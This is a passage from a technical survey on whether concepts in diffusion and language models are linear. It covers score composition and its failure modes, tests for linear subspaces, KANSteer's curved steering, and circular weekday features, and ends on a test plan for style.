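| Features of a sparse autoencoder | Yes | Yes | The user |

Gaintseva and colleagues took CASteer vectors from a single step of SDXL Turbo and used them at every step of SDXL. Without clipping, they could build the projection into the network's weights, so steering needed no extra computation. Surkov and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on one-step generation still reconstructed activations well over 20 steps of SDXL, and that the active features overlapped strongly between consecutive steps. These results support the idea that directions stay fixed across steps. Much of the early evidence that they also stay fixed across pictures comes from aligned faces,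 where the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place.

The claim that a fixed vector represents a concept is stronger than the claim that a recomputed subspace does, but the two are compatible because they concern different spaces. As with a small shift in the prompt's embedding, adding a small vector v to an activation changes the predicted noise by about J(yₜ)·v, where the matrix J(yₜ) depends on the noisy picture yₜ. The same v can therefore darken a beard at the top left of one picture and at the bottom right of another, because the layers after the edit respond to where the face is. If only a linear layer came after the edit, J would be the same for every picture, and v would change the same pixels in each one.

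A fixed vector v can act on a concept alone only if J(yₜ)·v lies in the score's subspace for that concept at every noisy picture. In 2023, Wang and colleagues left open how their subspaces relate to the directions in h-space, and none of the later methods described here comes with a proof of this condition. The theory behind MidSteer concerns the covariance between activations and labels, not the score, so it doesn't prove the condition either. The condition is easy to check for a given model by running the network on the same noisy picture with and without the steering vector, subtracting the predictions, and measuring how much of the difference lies in the span that concept algebra finds. For sex, this would take four runs, two for the steering vector and one each for "a man" and "a woman".

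Some recent methods do not use a fixed vector. *GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edits the picture itself in small steps. It slightly perturbs the starting noise, generates a group of similar pictures and uses the main differences between them as the available directions. After each step, it adds and removes a little noise to keep the picture realistic, and it regularly recomputes the directions. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) still edits activations, but moves them along a curve instead of a straight line, because they found that the activations for prompts describing intermediate values rarely fall on the line between the extremes.

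## Combining several concepts: when their contributions can be added

Most of the methods so far change one concept in a picture. Similar arithmetic can build a picture out of several concepts, such as objects in nine different places or a particular dog in the style of an oil painting. The program takes the score of each concept's distribution, subtracts the score of a common baseline distribution, and adds all the differences to the baseline:

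s(y) = s_b(y) + Σ [sᵢ(y) − s_b(y)].

For two concepts, the combined score is s₁ + s₂ − s_b. Since a score is the gradient of a log density, this is the score of a density proportional to p_b · (p₁/p_b) · (p₂/p_b), with one more factor for each further concept. Raters ranked this method, called score composition, below concept algebra for unusual pairs of subject and style. It needs one network run per concept and one for the baseline.

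### The usual justification and its gap

Nan Liu, Yilun Du and co-authors, who introduced the method for diffusion models, justified it with Bayes' rule. Their baseline is the unconditional distribution p(y), which covers all the training pictures. If two conditions c₁ and c₂ are independent given the picture, then

p(y | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(y | c₁) · p(y | c₂) / p(y).

The independence assumption seems harmless. A clear picture shows whether there is an object at the lower left and whether there is one at the upper right, so someone who can see the picture learns nothing more about one object from being told about the other.

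Bradley and colleagues point out that this argument cannot explain the method's most interesting successes, in which score composition produces pictures with more objects than any training picture contained. Suppose every training picture contains exactly one object. A picture with two objects then has probability zero under both conditions, so the formula also gives it probability zero. The event "an object in both places" never happens in this distribution, so p(y | c₁, c₂) is undefined.

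A small example shows what the formula does instead. Let a picture be a list of n numbers, one per place, where 1 means an object and 0 means none. Component i has a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, plus some noise, and the unconditional distribution p is an equal mixture of the components. We try to fill every place by composing all n components, and look at pictures whose entries all equal α. Such a picture is equally probable under every component and therefore under the mixture, so every ratio pᵢ/p equals 1 and only p remains. Among these pictures, p is highest at α = 1/n, so with four places every entry is 1/4 instead of the intended 1. If the baseline is the empty picture with the same noise, the peak is at α = 1.

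Conditions that are independent given the clean picture can still be dependent given the noisy one, as Yang and Fukumizu (2026) note in *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance*. For example, if every picture has one object and the noise leaves only a faint blur, learning that the object is at the lower left rules out its being at the upper right. When conditions are dependent in this way, the sum of their scores lacks the interaction term described earlier, which *CFGComposer* (2026) calls the "copula score".

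### Projective composition

Bradley and colleagues therefore first define a correct combination. For each component distribution pᵢ, one chooses a function Πᵢ that extracts the aspect pᵢ should contribute, such as the style or the pixels at the lower left. A distribution p̂ is a projective composition if, for every i, Πᵢ(y) has the same distribution whether y comes from p̂ or pᵢ. They call these functions projections, but any function is allowed, including nonlinear ones, whereas concept algebra uses linear projections.

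The definition compares only the extracted aspects, so p̂ can produce pictures that no component could produce. It does not guarantee that a distribution satisfying it exists or is unique. For example, it fixes how often each style and each subject occurs, but not how often a given style occurs with a given subject.

To show when adding scores achieves this, Bradley and colleagues introduce a condition called factorised conditionals. It requires a division of the picture's entries into separate sets M_b, M₁, …, M_k such that

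p_b(y) = p_b(y on M_b) · p_b(y on M₁) · … · p_b(y on M_k), and

pᵢ(y) = pᵢ(y on Mᵢ) · p_b(y outside Mᵢ).

In the baseline, the sets are independent of one another. To sample from component i, you can take a baseline picture and overwrite the entries in Mᵢ without looking at the other entries. An empty scene and scenes with one object in a fixed position roughly fit this description.

If the condition holds, the composed distribution takes the entries in each Mᵢ from component i and those in M_b from the baseline, and an ordinary diffusion sampler with exact scores generates it. The proof starts by dividing pᵢ by p_b, which cancels everything outside Mᵢ and leaves pᵢ(y on Mᵢ)/p_b(y on Mᵢ). Multiplying the baseline by this ratio replaces its factor for Mᵢ with the component's. Because a diffusion model adds independent noise to each entry, sets that were independent stay independent, so the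 condition holds at every noise level with the same sets. The sum of the noisy scores is therefore exactly the score of the noisy composition, and the user can compute it without knowing the sets.

### Orthogonal differences are not enough

Under factorised conditionals, the difference sᵢ − s_b is zero outside Mᵢ. The differences for two concepts therefore have no nonzero entries in common, so they are orthogonal. Orthogonality does not imply factorised conditionals, because the differences can be orthogonal even when the regions are dependent under the baseline.

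Suppose a picture has two entries, and in the baseline both have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The first concept shifts the mean to (2, 1) and the second shifts it to (1, 2), with the same variances and correlation. For clean pictures, the score differences from the baseline are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are orthogonal. But the composed distribution has mean (3, 3). If the first entry should behave as it does under the first concept and the second as it does under the second, the mean should be (2, 2). The composed mean is higher because each concept also raises the other's entry through the correlation. Adding noise of variance 1 changes the score differences to about (0.93, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.93), so they are orthogonal only for clean pictures.

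Orthogonality is not always necessary either. *Learning to Be Different* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes it as a consequence of factorised conditionals rather than a general requirement for successful composition.

### Concepts that share pixels

A style affects every pixel, so dividing up the pixels can't separate it from the subject. Bradley and colleagues extend their result to this case. If some smooth, invertible transformation turns pictures into features, and the condition holds for sets of features instead of sets of pixels, then the composed distribution is correct in terms of those features, even if nobody knows the transformation.

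Composing densities as p_b · (p₁/p_b) · (p₂/p_b) gives the same result before or after a change of coordinates, because the change multiplies every density by the same volume factor J(y). The factor cancels in each ratio and remains once, from p_b, as it should for a single density. A plain product p₁ · p₂ would contain the factor twice, so its result would depend on the coordinates.

However, this result concerns clean pictures, and a diffusion sampler works with noisy ones. The sampler needs the score of the composed distribution after noise is added, but it can only add the scores of the noisy components. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) also notes that composing and adding noise do not commute in general. They do commute if the transformation is a rotation or reflection, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. Under other transformations, independent noise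 in the pixels becomes correlated noise in the features. For instance, if the features are y₁ − y₂ and y₂, the noise in y₂ enters both.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error for Gaussian distributions centred at zero. For example, a single entry might have variance 10 in one component, 1 in the other and 20 in the baseline. Multiplying densities adds the reciprocals of their variances, and dividing subtracts them, so the correct variance is 1/(1/10 + 1 − 1/20) ≈ 0.95. A deterministic sampler that adds the exact noisy scores instead produces 10 · 1/20 = 0.5. If the baseline variance is 10, the first component has the same variance as the baseline in this entry, and both calculations give 1.

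### An abrupt failure

Adding scores can cause errors much worse than a wrong variance. Bradley and colleagues trained a model on pictures of one coloured square in one of four places, then added the scores for two colours. Combining red and blue gave a red square and a blue square, but combining red and yellow only ever gave a single yellow square.

A picture with two places, each with a red and a green intensity, illustrates their explanation. A red square is (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 0), and a yellow one is (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The features at each place are "red minus green" and "green". A red square changes only the first feature and a yellow square only the second, so the condition holds if the clean pictures vary slightly in the right way. The correct composition places the two squares independently, so they are in the same place half the time.

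With added noise of standard deviation σ, the composed density gives each arrangement a weight of about exp(u·v/σ²), where u and v are the vectors of the two squares. Their dot product is 1 if the squares share a place and 0 if they do not. At σ = 0.5, an arrangement in which they share a place is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as one in which they do not. This preference grows as the noise falls, until the noise is about as small as the variation in the clean pictures, and then it drops sharply. If that variation is 0.1, the factor is e²⁰ at σ = 0.1, about 2.6 at σ = 0.01 and exactly 1 with no noise. By then the sampler has already placed the squares, and its last steps are too small to move them. For red and blue, the dot product is always 0, so no preference arises.

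This example shows why Wang and colleagues require causal separability at every noise level. The clean pictures are separable, so the composed score is correct for them, but it is wrong at almost every sampling step before the end. In small synthetic examples, Bradley and colleagues got correct samples by using Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly follows the score of the clean distribution and adds a little noise. For coloured objects in realistic scenes, a sampler that adds corrections of this kind to each diffusion step still failed.

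### Objects in nine places

To test the theory on pictures, Bradley and colleagues used CLEVR, a program that renders scenes of simple solid objects. They tried to combine up to nine places, with three choices of component and baseline:

| Each component | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a fixed place | Empty scene | Works for several objects, then gets worse |
| One object at a fixed place | One object at a random place | Fails, often with no objects at all |
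| One object at a fixed place and 0 to 4 others at random | 1 to 5 objects at random | Goes beyond five objects, with flaws at high numbers |

The first two rows use the same components, so the difference between them comes only from the baseline. The failure in the second row resembles the example with a quarter of an object in each place. In the first row, the condition holds only roughly, because objects cast shadows on one another and can hide one another, and these effects add up as the scene gains objects.

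The third row uses an unconditional baseline, in line with the Bayes argument, and still works. When a scene contains many random objects, fixing one of them hardly changes the rest, so the unconditional distribution is close to a baseline in which the places are independent. For n places, each occupied with probability q, Bradley and colleagues calculate that the mean squared relative difference between the two distributions is (1 − q)/(nq). With q = 0.3, this is 0.26 for nine places and 0.02 for a hundred. They suggest that the empty prompt often works well as a baseline in text-to-image models because ordinary pictures contain many things.

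### Colours, dogs and hats

With CLEVR objects of different colours, yellow combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta but not with brown, grey, green or red. Yellow objects have about the same red and green intensities as the grey background and differ from it only in the blue channel. Blue, cyan and magenta objects match the background in the blue channel, so yellow and each of these colours change separate entries. Red combined only with cyan, which fits the same pattern.

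Whether two colours can be combined therefore depends on what surrounds them, so it is hard to predict from their names alone. Red and blue could be combined for the squares, where each colour adds to a single channel, but not for objects on a grey background.

The channels don't help in this way for text prompts. In SDXL, combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" failed, but combining "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat. Bradley and colleagues used the empty prompt as the baseline and no guidance in both cases. They present single pictures, so the two examples illustrate the theory but don't measure how often it holds.

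These results suggest that the baseline should contain what the components share and nothing they are meant to add. To combine a couch and a painting in a living room, "an empty living room" is in principle a better baseline than the empty prompt, and the components should describe the same room. Each concept should also change something the others leave alone, such as a subject, a style or an accessory. Two subjects interfere with each other in the same part of the picture unless the prompts give them different places. Liu and co-authors successfully combined "A blue bird on a tree" with "A red car behind the tree", but combining "A bird" with "A flower" failed.

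Even simple attributes can break the second rule. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on simple figures and found that size and shape were hard to recombine. This is probably because a circle has a different area than a square or triangle with the same radius.

### Errors in the learned scores

So far the scores have been exact. A trained network is accurate only near pictures like those it has seen, and a new combination may be far from all of them. Soiffer and colleagues separated this error from the one caused by noise. They used two-dimensional bell curves, for which the exact scores are known, and compared them with the scores of a network trained on 10,000 samples. They also tried a correction method that generates many samples side by side, gives each a weight that accounts for the noise error, and copies the samples with high weights.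 The entries are distances from the correct distribution, so lower is better:

| Factorised conditionals? | Target common in training data? | Exact scores | Exact, corrected | Learned scores | Learned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| No | Yes | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| No | No | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.83 |

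The correction repairs the damage done by noise when the scores are exact, but makes the result several times worse when the scores are learned and the target is unfamiliar, because the weights then depend largely on the network's errors. A better sampler therefore cannot fix a combination for which the network's scores are wrong.

Soiffer and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures of rooms. A couch and a wall painting occupy different regions, while a couch and a coffee table both need floor space. When the training data contained many rooms with both objects, plain addition usually produced the couch and painting but often failed with the couch and table, where the correction helped. When only about 2% of the pictures in each component had both objects, the couch and painting appeared together only occasionally, while the couch and table never did and their pictures were badly warped.

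### When a single model learns to combine

Most users put all the concepts into one prompt and rely on the network to combine them, rather than adding scores. Bradley asked when a single network can do this for more objects than it saw in training. She uses local conditional scores, in which the score at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and on the few conditions relevant to it. She proves that if each condition controls its own separate region, the score has this form exactly when the distribution splits into independent regions. Locality implies independence because, if the score in each region doesn't depend on pixels in the others, the log density is a sum with one term per region, so the density is a product.

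Bradley trained networks on CLEVR scenes and then requested up to 12 objects at given places. The networks differed in how they received the places. The numbers show the most objects each could draw, by the lenient standard that all the requested objects appear at least half the time and at most two are missing in at least 90% of pictures:

| How the network receives places | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 | Trained on 1 to 5 |
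|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one random object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one random object, local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first network trained on one to three objects had learned local scores without being forced to. At high noise, the score near each requested place depended mainly on the condition for that place. The scores of the second and third networks were not local. Bradley then forced the second to be local by having it process overlapping patches, each with only the conditions that fell inside it, and its limit rose from two objects to nine. With patches as large as the whole picture, the network failed again, so the improvement came from locality and not from another feature of the design.

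SDXL does not have this kind of locality in its pixels. For a prompt that placed a dog, a horse and a cat side by side, removing any one word changed the score by nearly the same amount at different places in the picture. The model also rarely generated all three animals correctly. Concepts such as style and subject could still be local in the network's internal features, where Bradley found them partly distinct. But since adding noise does not commute with the transformation to features, the network would have to learn a different transformation for every noise level. She leaves open how feasible that is.

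Bradley also proves that noise makes nearly independent regions more independent. This is consistent with the failure with red and yellow squares, because her regions are fixed sets of pixels, whereas noise can create dependence between features that share pixels.

### Adding scores only when it matters

When a network has not learned to combine its conditions, adding scores can help. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that networks got worse at unseen combinations as the researchers held more of them out of training, especially for spatial relations. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, tested the remedy on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained on a restricted set of pairs and requested eight unseen pairs, with 300 pictures of each. A classifier counted the pictures in which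 either digit was wrong:

| Model | Both digits as one condition | Separate scores added |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 323 | 171 |
| Flow matching | 158 | 99 |

Adding scores reduced the errors by 47% and 37%, but increased them in the earlier experiment by Gaudi and colleagues with coloured digits. One plausible reason is that the two digits here occupy separate halves of the picture, while a coloured digit's colour and shape share the same pixels.

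Doan and colleagues then added the separate scores during only part of the process and used the joint condition for the rest. For the diffusion model, adding the scores in the first 15% of the steps raised accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5%, most of the gain from adding them throughout. Adding the scores takes three model runs per step instead of two, so doing it only in these steps increases total computation by just 7.5%. For flow matching, the best period was between 10% and 25% of the way through, and accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points from a baseline of 94.2%.

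They describe the joint and added predictions as nearly identical at the very start of generation. But the best period for the diffusion model began with the first step, so a small disagreement while the layout forms may matter more than a large one later.

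## Testing whether a concept is a linear subspace

An edit can produce the right picture even if the concept has no subspace of its own. A direction for sex might work only on portraits, or later layers might turn a poor edit into a plausible picture. A test of the hypothesis must be able to show that it is false, and the available tests can refute different parts of it.

### Five tests and what each can refute

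| Test | What a failure refutes |
|---|---|
| Measure the shift from one value to another in several contexts | That the concept and the context are composable |
| Fit the vectors on some combinations and predict the others | That the fitted structure holds beyond the data behind it |
| Edit one concept and measure the others | That the edit acts on its target alone |
| Look at values between the extremes | That the concept lies along a single direction |
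| Repeat the measurement with random directions and an untrained network | That the structure is specific to the concept, or that it comes from training |

Checking for equal shifts takes four prompts at one noisy picture, such as a man and a woman in a photo and in a painting. If sex and medium are composable, changing the man to a woman shifts the prediction equally in both media, so the interaction, which is the difference between the two shifts, is zero. In a real network it is never exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it can be without counting against composability. The tester can estimate this by rewording a prompt. "An oil painting of a woman" and "a woman, painted in oils" have practically the same concept distribution, so by the definition of Wang and colleagues they should have the same vector. If the network's predictions for them differ, an interaction of about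 that size is weak evidence against composability. Passing the test supports composability only in the contexts tried, so a direction that works for nurses and kings may still fail for deer.

Held-out combinations matter because an additive fit explains some of the variance even when the vectors are unrelated. For an m by n table of random, unrelated vectors, it explains on average about (m + n − 2)/(mn − 1) of the variance, which is 18% for a ten-by-ten table and 67% for a two-by-two table. Predicting held-out vectors removes this advantage. In a two-by-two table of random vectors, computing the fourth vector additively from the other three gives three times the squared error of guessing the average of those three.

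Linear probes have a similar problem. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier can divide up to 3,073 vectors into any two groups, as long as the vectors have no special alignment. Lee and colleagues describe a control by Hewitt and Liang, who compared a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that the representation has no information about. Accuracy on unseen combinations is a further safeguard. Uselis and colleagues found a link between this accuracy and additivity in image encoders, whether the classifiers trained on 0.1% or 99.9% of all combinations.

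When an edit changes something it should have preserved, the spanning prompts may have differed in more than the target concept, or the subspaces may not be orthogonal. This failure is therefore evidence only against the particular direction or projection tested, and a better one may exist. A finding of no change is reliable only if the measurement could have detected a change. A classifier that cannot distinguish a 30-year-old from a 50-year-old, for example, cannot show that an edit preserved age.

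Random directions should be as long as the real edit, since a longer vector changes the image more. They should also preferably be drawn from differences between the network's own predictions rather than from pure noise. Any two predictions for the same partly denoised portrait differ mostly around the face, so a direction for sex will beat pure noise just because it changes that region. Beating a random baseline shows only that the vectors have more structure than the baseline, and even highly structured vectors can be far from additive.

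### Why right angles prove little

Random vectors with many entries are nearly orthogonal, so nearly orthogonal concept directions are weak evidence that a model separates its concepts, though several of the studies above took them as a sign of it. If two vectors each have d entries, chosen at random from +1 and −1, their dot product is a sum of d random signs, which is typically about √d in size. Both vectors have length √d, so their cosine is typically about √d/d = 1/√d in size. For the 16,384 entries of Stable Diffusion's compressed picture, that is about 0.008.

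*Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) points out that the number of random vectors one can draw before any two noticeably overlap grows exponentially with the dimension. By a standard bound, one could draw more than 10¹⁷ vectors with 16,384 entries before expecting a single pair with a cosine above 0.1. Training can also produce nearly orthogonal vectors. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the model tended to learn them given enough dimensions, whether or not the concepts depended on one another.

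Angles between vectors can also mislead. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two different features can have almost the same direction, and that the vector used to store a feature can be almost at right angles to the vector used to read it. Neither can happen if all these vectors have lengths close to 1, but a trained network need not meet that condition.

Suppose the shift from man to woman in photos has a cosine of 0.5 with the same shift in paintings. Chance cannot explain this, because 0.5 is 64 times the typical value for random vectors of that dimension. But the two shifts are still 60 degrees apart, so they are far from equal, as composability requires them to be.

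### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Suppose a layer's activation has two entries. The first is 0 in pictures of men and 2 in pictures of women, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although later layers would turn a positive value into female features. A man is at (0, 0) and a woman at (2, 0). If a program replaces the man's component along the direction (1, 1) with the woman's, the activation becomes (1, 1) and the picture becomes more female. The network uses neither entry in normal operation, so this change doesn't show that the program has found the network's direction for sex.

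Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that editing a subspace in a language model can activate what they call a dormant pathway, which changes the output just as changing the real feature would. They conclude that such edits can still be useful evidence but need support from other tests.

One such test is to copy the whole activation instead of a part of it. In the example, replacing (0, 0) with (2, 0) doesn't change the output, which shows that the effect of copying only a part was misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can be larger only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Here the difference (2, 0) splits into (1, 1), which moves the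 output by +1, and (1, −1), which moves it by −1.

Excesses of this kind are common in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark for language models, a trained subspace typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained the subspace to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Differences of means avoid this problem because they are computed without using an edit's effect, but offsets optimized until CLIP detects the desired change, as in the early work on h-space, are still subject to it.

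The concern that some entries of a representation go unused is smaller when the representation is the score, because the sampler computes the next picture directly from the predicted noise and uses every entry. It is still uncertain how the network will respond at the next step to a picture it would not have produced itself.

### Between the extremes: KANSteer

Butt and colleagues, whose work on curved steering came up earlier, ran the strongest recent test of intermediate values in image models. They applied their method, KANSteer, to FLUX.1. For each concept, they wrote five prompts that differ only in one phrase, taken from an ordered scale. For example, hair is "straight", "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" or "coily", and a face is "sobbing", "frowning", "neutral", "smiling" or "laughing". They generated all five pictures from the same starting noise to keep the layout and background similar.

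They then recorded the 3,072-entry vector that block 18 of the network adds to each of the picture's 4,096 patches. This block matters for these concepts, because when they deleted its contribution, the hair lost its curl and the face lost its expression. They left out the 1% of patches with the longest vectors. The longest were 120 to 160 times the median length and would have dominated the fit, although deleting them had no visible effect on the concept.

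If a concept lies along one direction, the three middle levels should be on the straight line through the two extremes. Butt and colleagues measured how far they are from it with a residual norm ρ, which is 0 if the displacement from the first level to a middle level is entirely along the line and 1 if it is perpendicular to it. They estimated the line from 700 seeds, measured ρ on other seeds and corrected for noise. ρ was above 0.4 for every concept at every middle level, and typically above 0.7.

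The bend is large whether ρ is a ratio of lengths or of squared lengths, but neither definition supports the paper's conclusion that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line. If ρ is a ratio of lengths, then by Pythagoras a displacement of length 1 with ρ = 0.7 has a component of √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71 along the line, which is 51% of its squared length. At ρ = 0.4 the component is 0.92. If ρ is a ratio of squared lengths, 30% is right for a typical level, but the best level could keep almost 60%.

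Suppose three levels of a concept are at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The displacement from the first level to the middle one makes an angle of 45 degrees with the line between the extremes, so ρ is 0.71. A linear probe can still identify the levels perfectly, because their first coordinates are 0, 1 and 2. But a straight path from one extreme to the other passes through (1, 0) and never gets closer than 1 unit to the middle level. Butt and colleagues call such a concept "linearly identifiable" but not "linearly traversable".

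The pictures showed roughly this. With a fixed direction, the hair stayed straight as the strength increased, then suddenly curled, and a young face became elderly with few intermediate ages.

KANSteer replaces the line with a curve. One part of a small network assigns each patch a position z on the curve, and another part gives every entry of the activation as a smooth function γ of that position. To steer by an amount α, the program adds γ(z + α) − γ(z) to the activation. If γ is a straight line, the sum is the same everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary steering. Butt and colleagues fitted the curve once, on the one-step version of FLUX.1-schnell, and compared it with a straight line. FID here measures the distance from pictures made by prompting for each level directly, and the last two columns give the share of the activation's change that each fit leaves unexplained:

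| Model | FID, line | FID, curve | Unexplained, line | Unexplained, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 47.9 | 28.6 | 62% | 47% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 38.2 | 28.3 | 49% | 45% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 46.7 | 33.8 | 54% | 48% |

Replacing the straight line with a curve improves the pictures much more than the fit. Even in the first row, where the curve's advantage is greatest, it leaves almost half of the change unexplained, so a single curve shared by all patches and seeds is also a poor description of the concept. When Butt and colleagues fitted the line and the curve on the first three levels and steered across all five, the curve again did better, with an FID of 61.7 against 89.1, but it did worse than a straight line fitted to all five levels.

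The fitted curves also look straighter when measured by variance than by ρ. The best straight line misses 25% of the curve's variance for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. The two measurements are compatible, since in the three-point example ρ is 0.71 and the best line misses exactly 25% of the variance. A straight line can therefore capture most of a path's variance and still miss its middle level badly.

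Part of the curvature comes from the choice of concepts. A chrysalis is not halfway between a caterpillar and a butterfly, and autumn leaves appear in neither spring nor deep winter, so we shouldn't expect those paths to be straight. Hair curliness is a fairer test, and it gave the clearest result. The changes predicted by the curve had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the real changes, compared with 0.20 for those predicted by the line.

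KANSteer also differs from a fixed direction in two ways, because it follows a curve and can add a different vector to each patch. Its vector depends on the patch's current position on the curve, so it can treat hair and background differently, while a fixed direction adds the same vector to every patch. Comparing KANSteer with a straight line that has a separate step length for each patch would show how much of the improvement comes from the curve.

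The result is strong evidence against a single fixed direction for these concepts at this block, but not against a subspace. Any five points lie in a flat space of at most four dimensions, so five levels could never refute a four-dimensional subspace. Wang and colleagues' bound of L − 1 dimensions is also four for a concept with five values. Testing the subspace would require finding it with one subject and trying it on another, but each KANSteer concept has only one template, such as a young woman in a white shirt for hair curliness. The experiment also does not test the subspaces of the score, which change with every noisy picture.

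### Weekdays on a circle

Language models provide a clearer example of a concept that needs more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) aim to distinguish true two-dimensional features from pairs of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be independent. A circle cannot be split this way because its coordinates constrain each other. If the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1.

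To find such features, they grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and examined the space that each group spans. They found that the weekdays and the months each form a circle. They regard these features as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and as nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B obeys something very close to composability. They took passages of web text that end in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the other six days. Across passages, the vectors for a given day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Once they subtracted the average of each passage's seven vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. So the context mostly shifts all seven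 days by the same amount, as composability requires. The match is not exact, because some scatter remains.

The points between neighbouring days on the circle seem to have no meaning. Explicit clock times shift a day's vector in the direction expected if late Monday lay between Monday and Tuesday, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. "Very rainy" shifts it about as much. When Gupta and colleagues pushed the activation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day, the model's predicted departure hour for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same length along a direction for "late" that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by 1.1 hours, and a push in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours.

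They also found that moving around the circle at an early layer changes the output in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly in between. Jumps can therefore occur even when a program follows a curve through the right points, so in KANSteer's case the jumps in steered pictures are not enough to show that the path is curved. The better evidence is that the curve produced wavy hair and middle-aged faces where the line did not.

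A circle in the activations may also play no part in a given computation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked the same model questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August halfway around the circle. It combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last word of the question, but a probe could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from a question about months into a plain addition problem, the model gave the sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

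Engels and colleagues concluded from their own interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use the circles in such tasks. The findings are compatible if the circles represent the month in the question and the month in the answer, while the models do the addition in other directions.

### Naming the claim before testing it

These results show why a question like "Are concepts linear?" is too vague to answer. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Otherwise, its defenders can respond to any counterexample by saying that some other feature or layer is linear.

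A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined, as it did for a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which made the representation look nonlinear. Probes on the same network that classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a model forms a representation and whether it uses it. A feature is linearly represented if a linear function of the activations predicts it to within a stated error. The model uses the representation if a specified change to it produces the corresponding change in the output. Testing the first claim requires a probe and testing the second requires an intervention, because success in one test does not establish the other claim.

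To be clear and testable, a claim about whether a concept is linear in a diffusion model has to specify the noise level as well as the location in the model, and the noisy images as well as the prompts. KANSteer's result, for example, is that a single direction does not fit five levels of curliness in portraits of one kind of person, at block 18 of FLUX.1-schnell run with one step.

Each claim covers very little, however, and companies replace their models every few months. Lee and colleagues accept these limits, and contrast the models with the universe physicists study, which does not change overnight. General knowledge would have to come from patterns across many narrow tests. They cite one such pattern from language models, where relations that occur often in the training data, such as country and capital, tend to have linear representations, while rare ones, such as company and chief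 executive, do not.

### When a local approximation is enough

Whether a concept is exactly linear may not matter much for editing pictures, because a straight line can approximate a curved concept well over a short distance. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends only 0.005 away from the circle, while a step of 1 ends 0.41 away. Halving a short step cuts the error to about a quarter, so a program can follow a curve closely if it takes small steps and recomputes the direction after each one.

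Zhang and colleagues built GeoEdit on this principle. They prove that the directions it finds from slightly perturbed pictures approach the true local directions as the perturbations and the curvature get smaller. They also warn that local approximation errors accumulate over several steps.

The reply defends the methods well but the hypothesis only weakly, because every smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Composability concerns full-sized changes, such as from man to woman or from photo to woodcut. Concept algebra depends on this stronger property because it replaces the whole component at each step.

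### A test plan for style

Style is a good candidate for a full test, since the method of Wang and colleagues did well on it but their study compared it with neither a random subspace nor prompt switching. The plan starts by fixing the four items that Lee and colleagues ask for:

- **Model:** one release of a current flow-matching model with downloadable weights, run without guidance.
- **Place:** the predicted velocity at three noise levels, t = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.
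- **Feature:** 12 named styles, such as woodcut, watercolour and Fauvism.
- **Data:** 12 subjects, including people, animals, buildings and objects, with 20 seeds each. Four of the subjects stay untouched until the thresholds are final.

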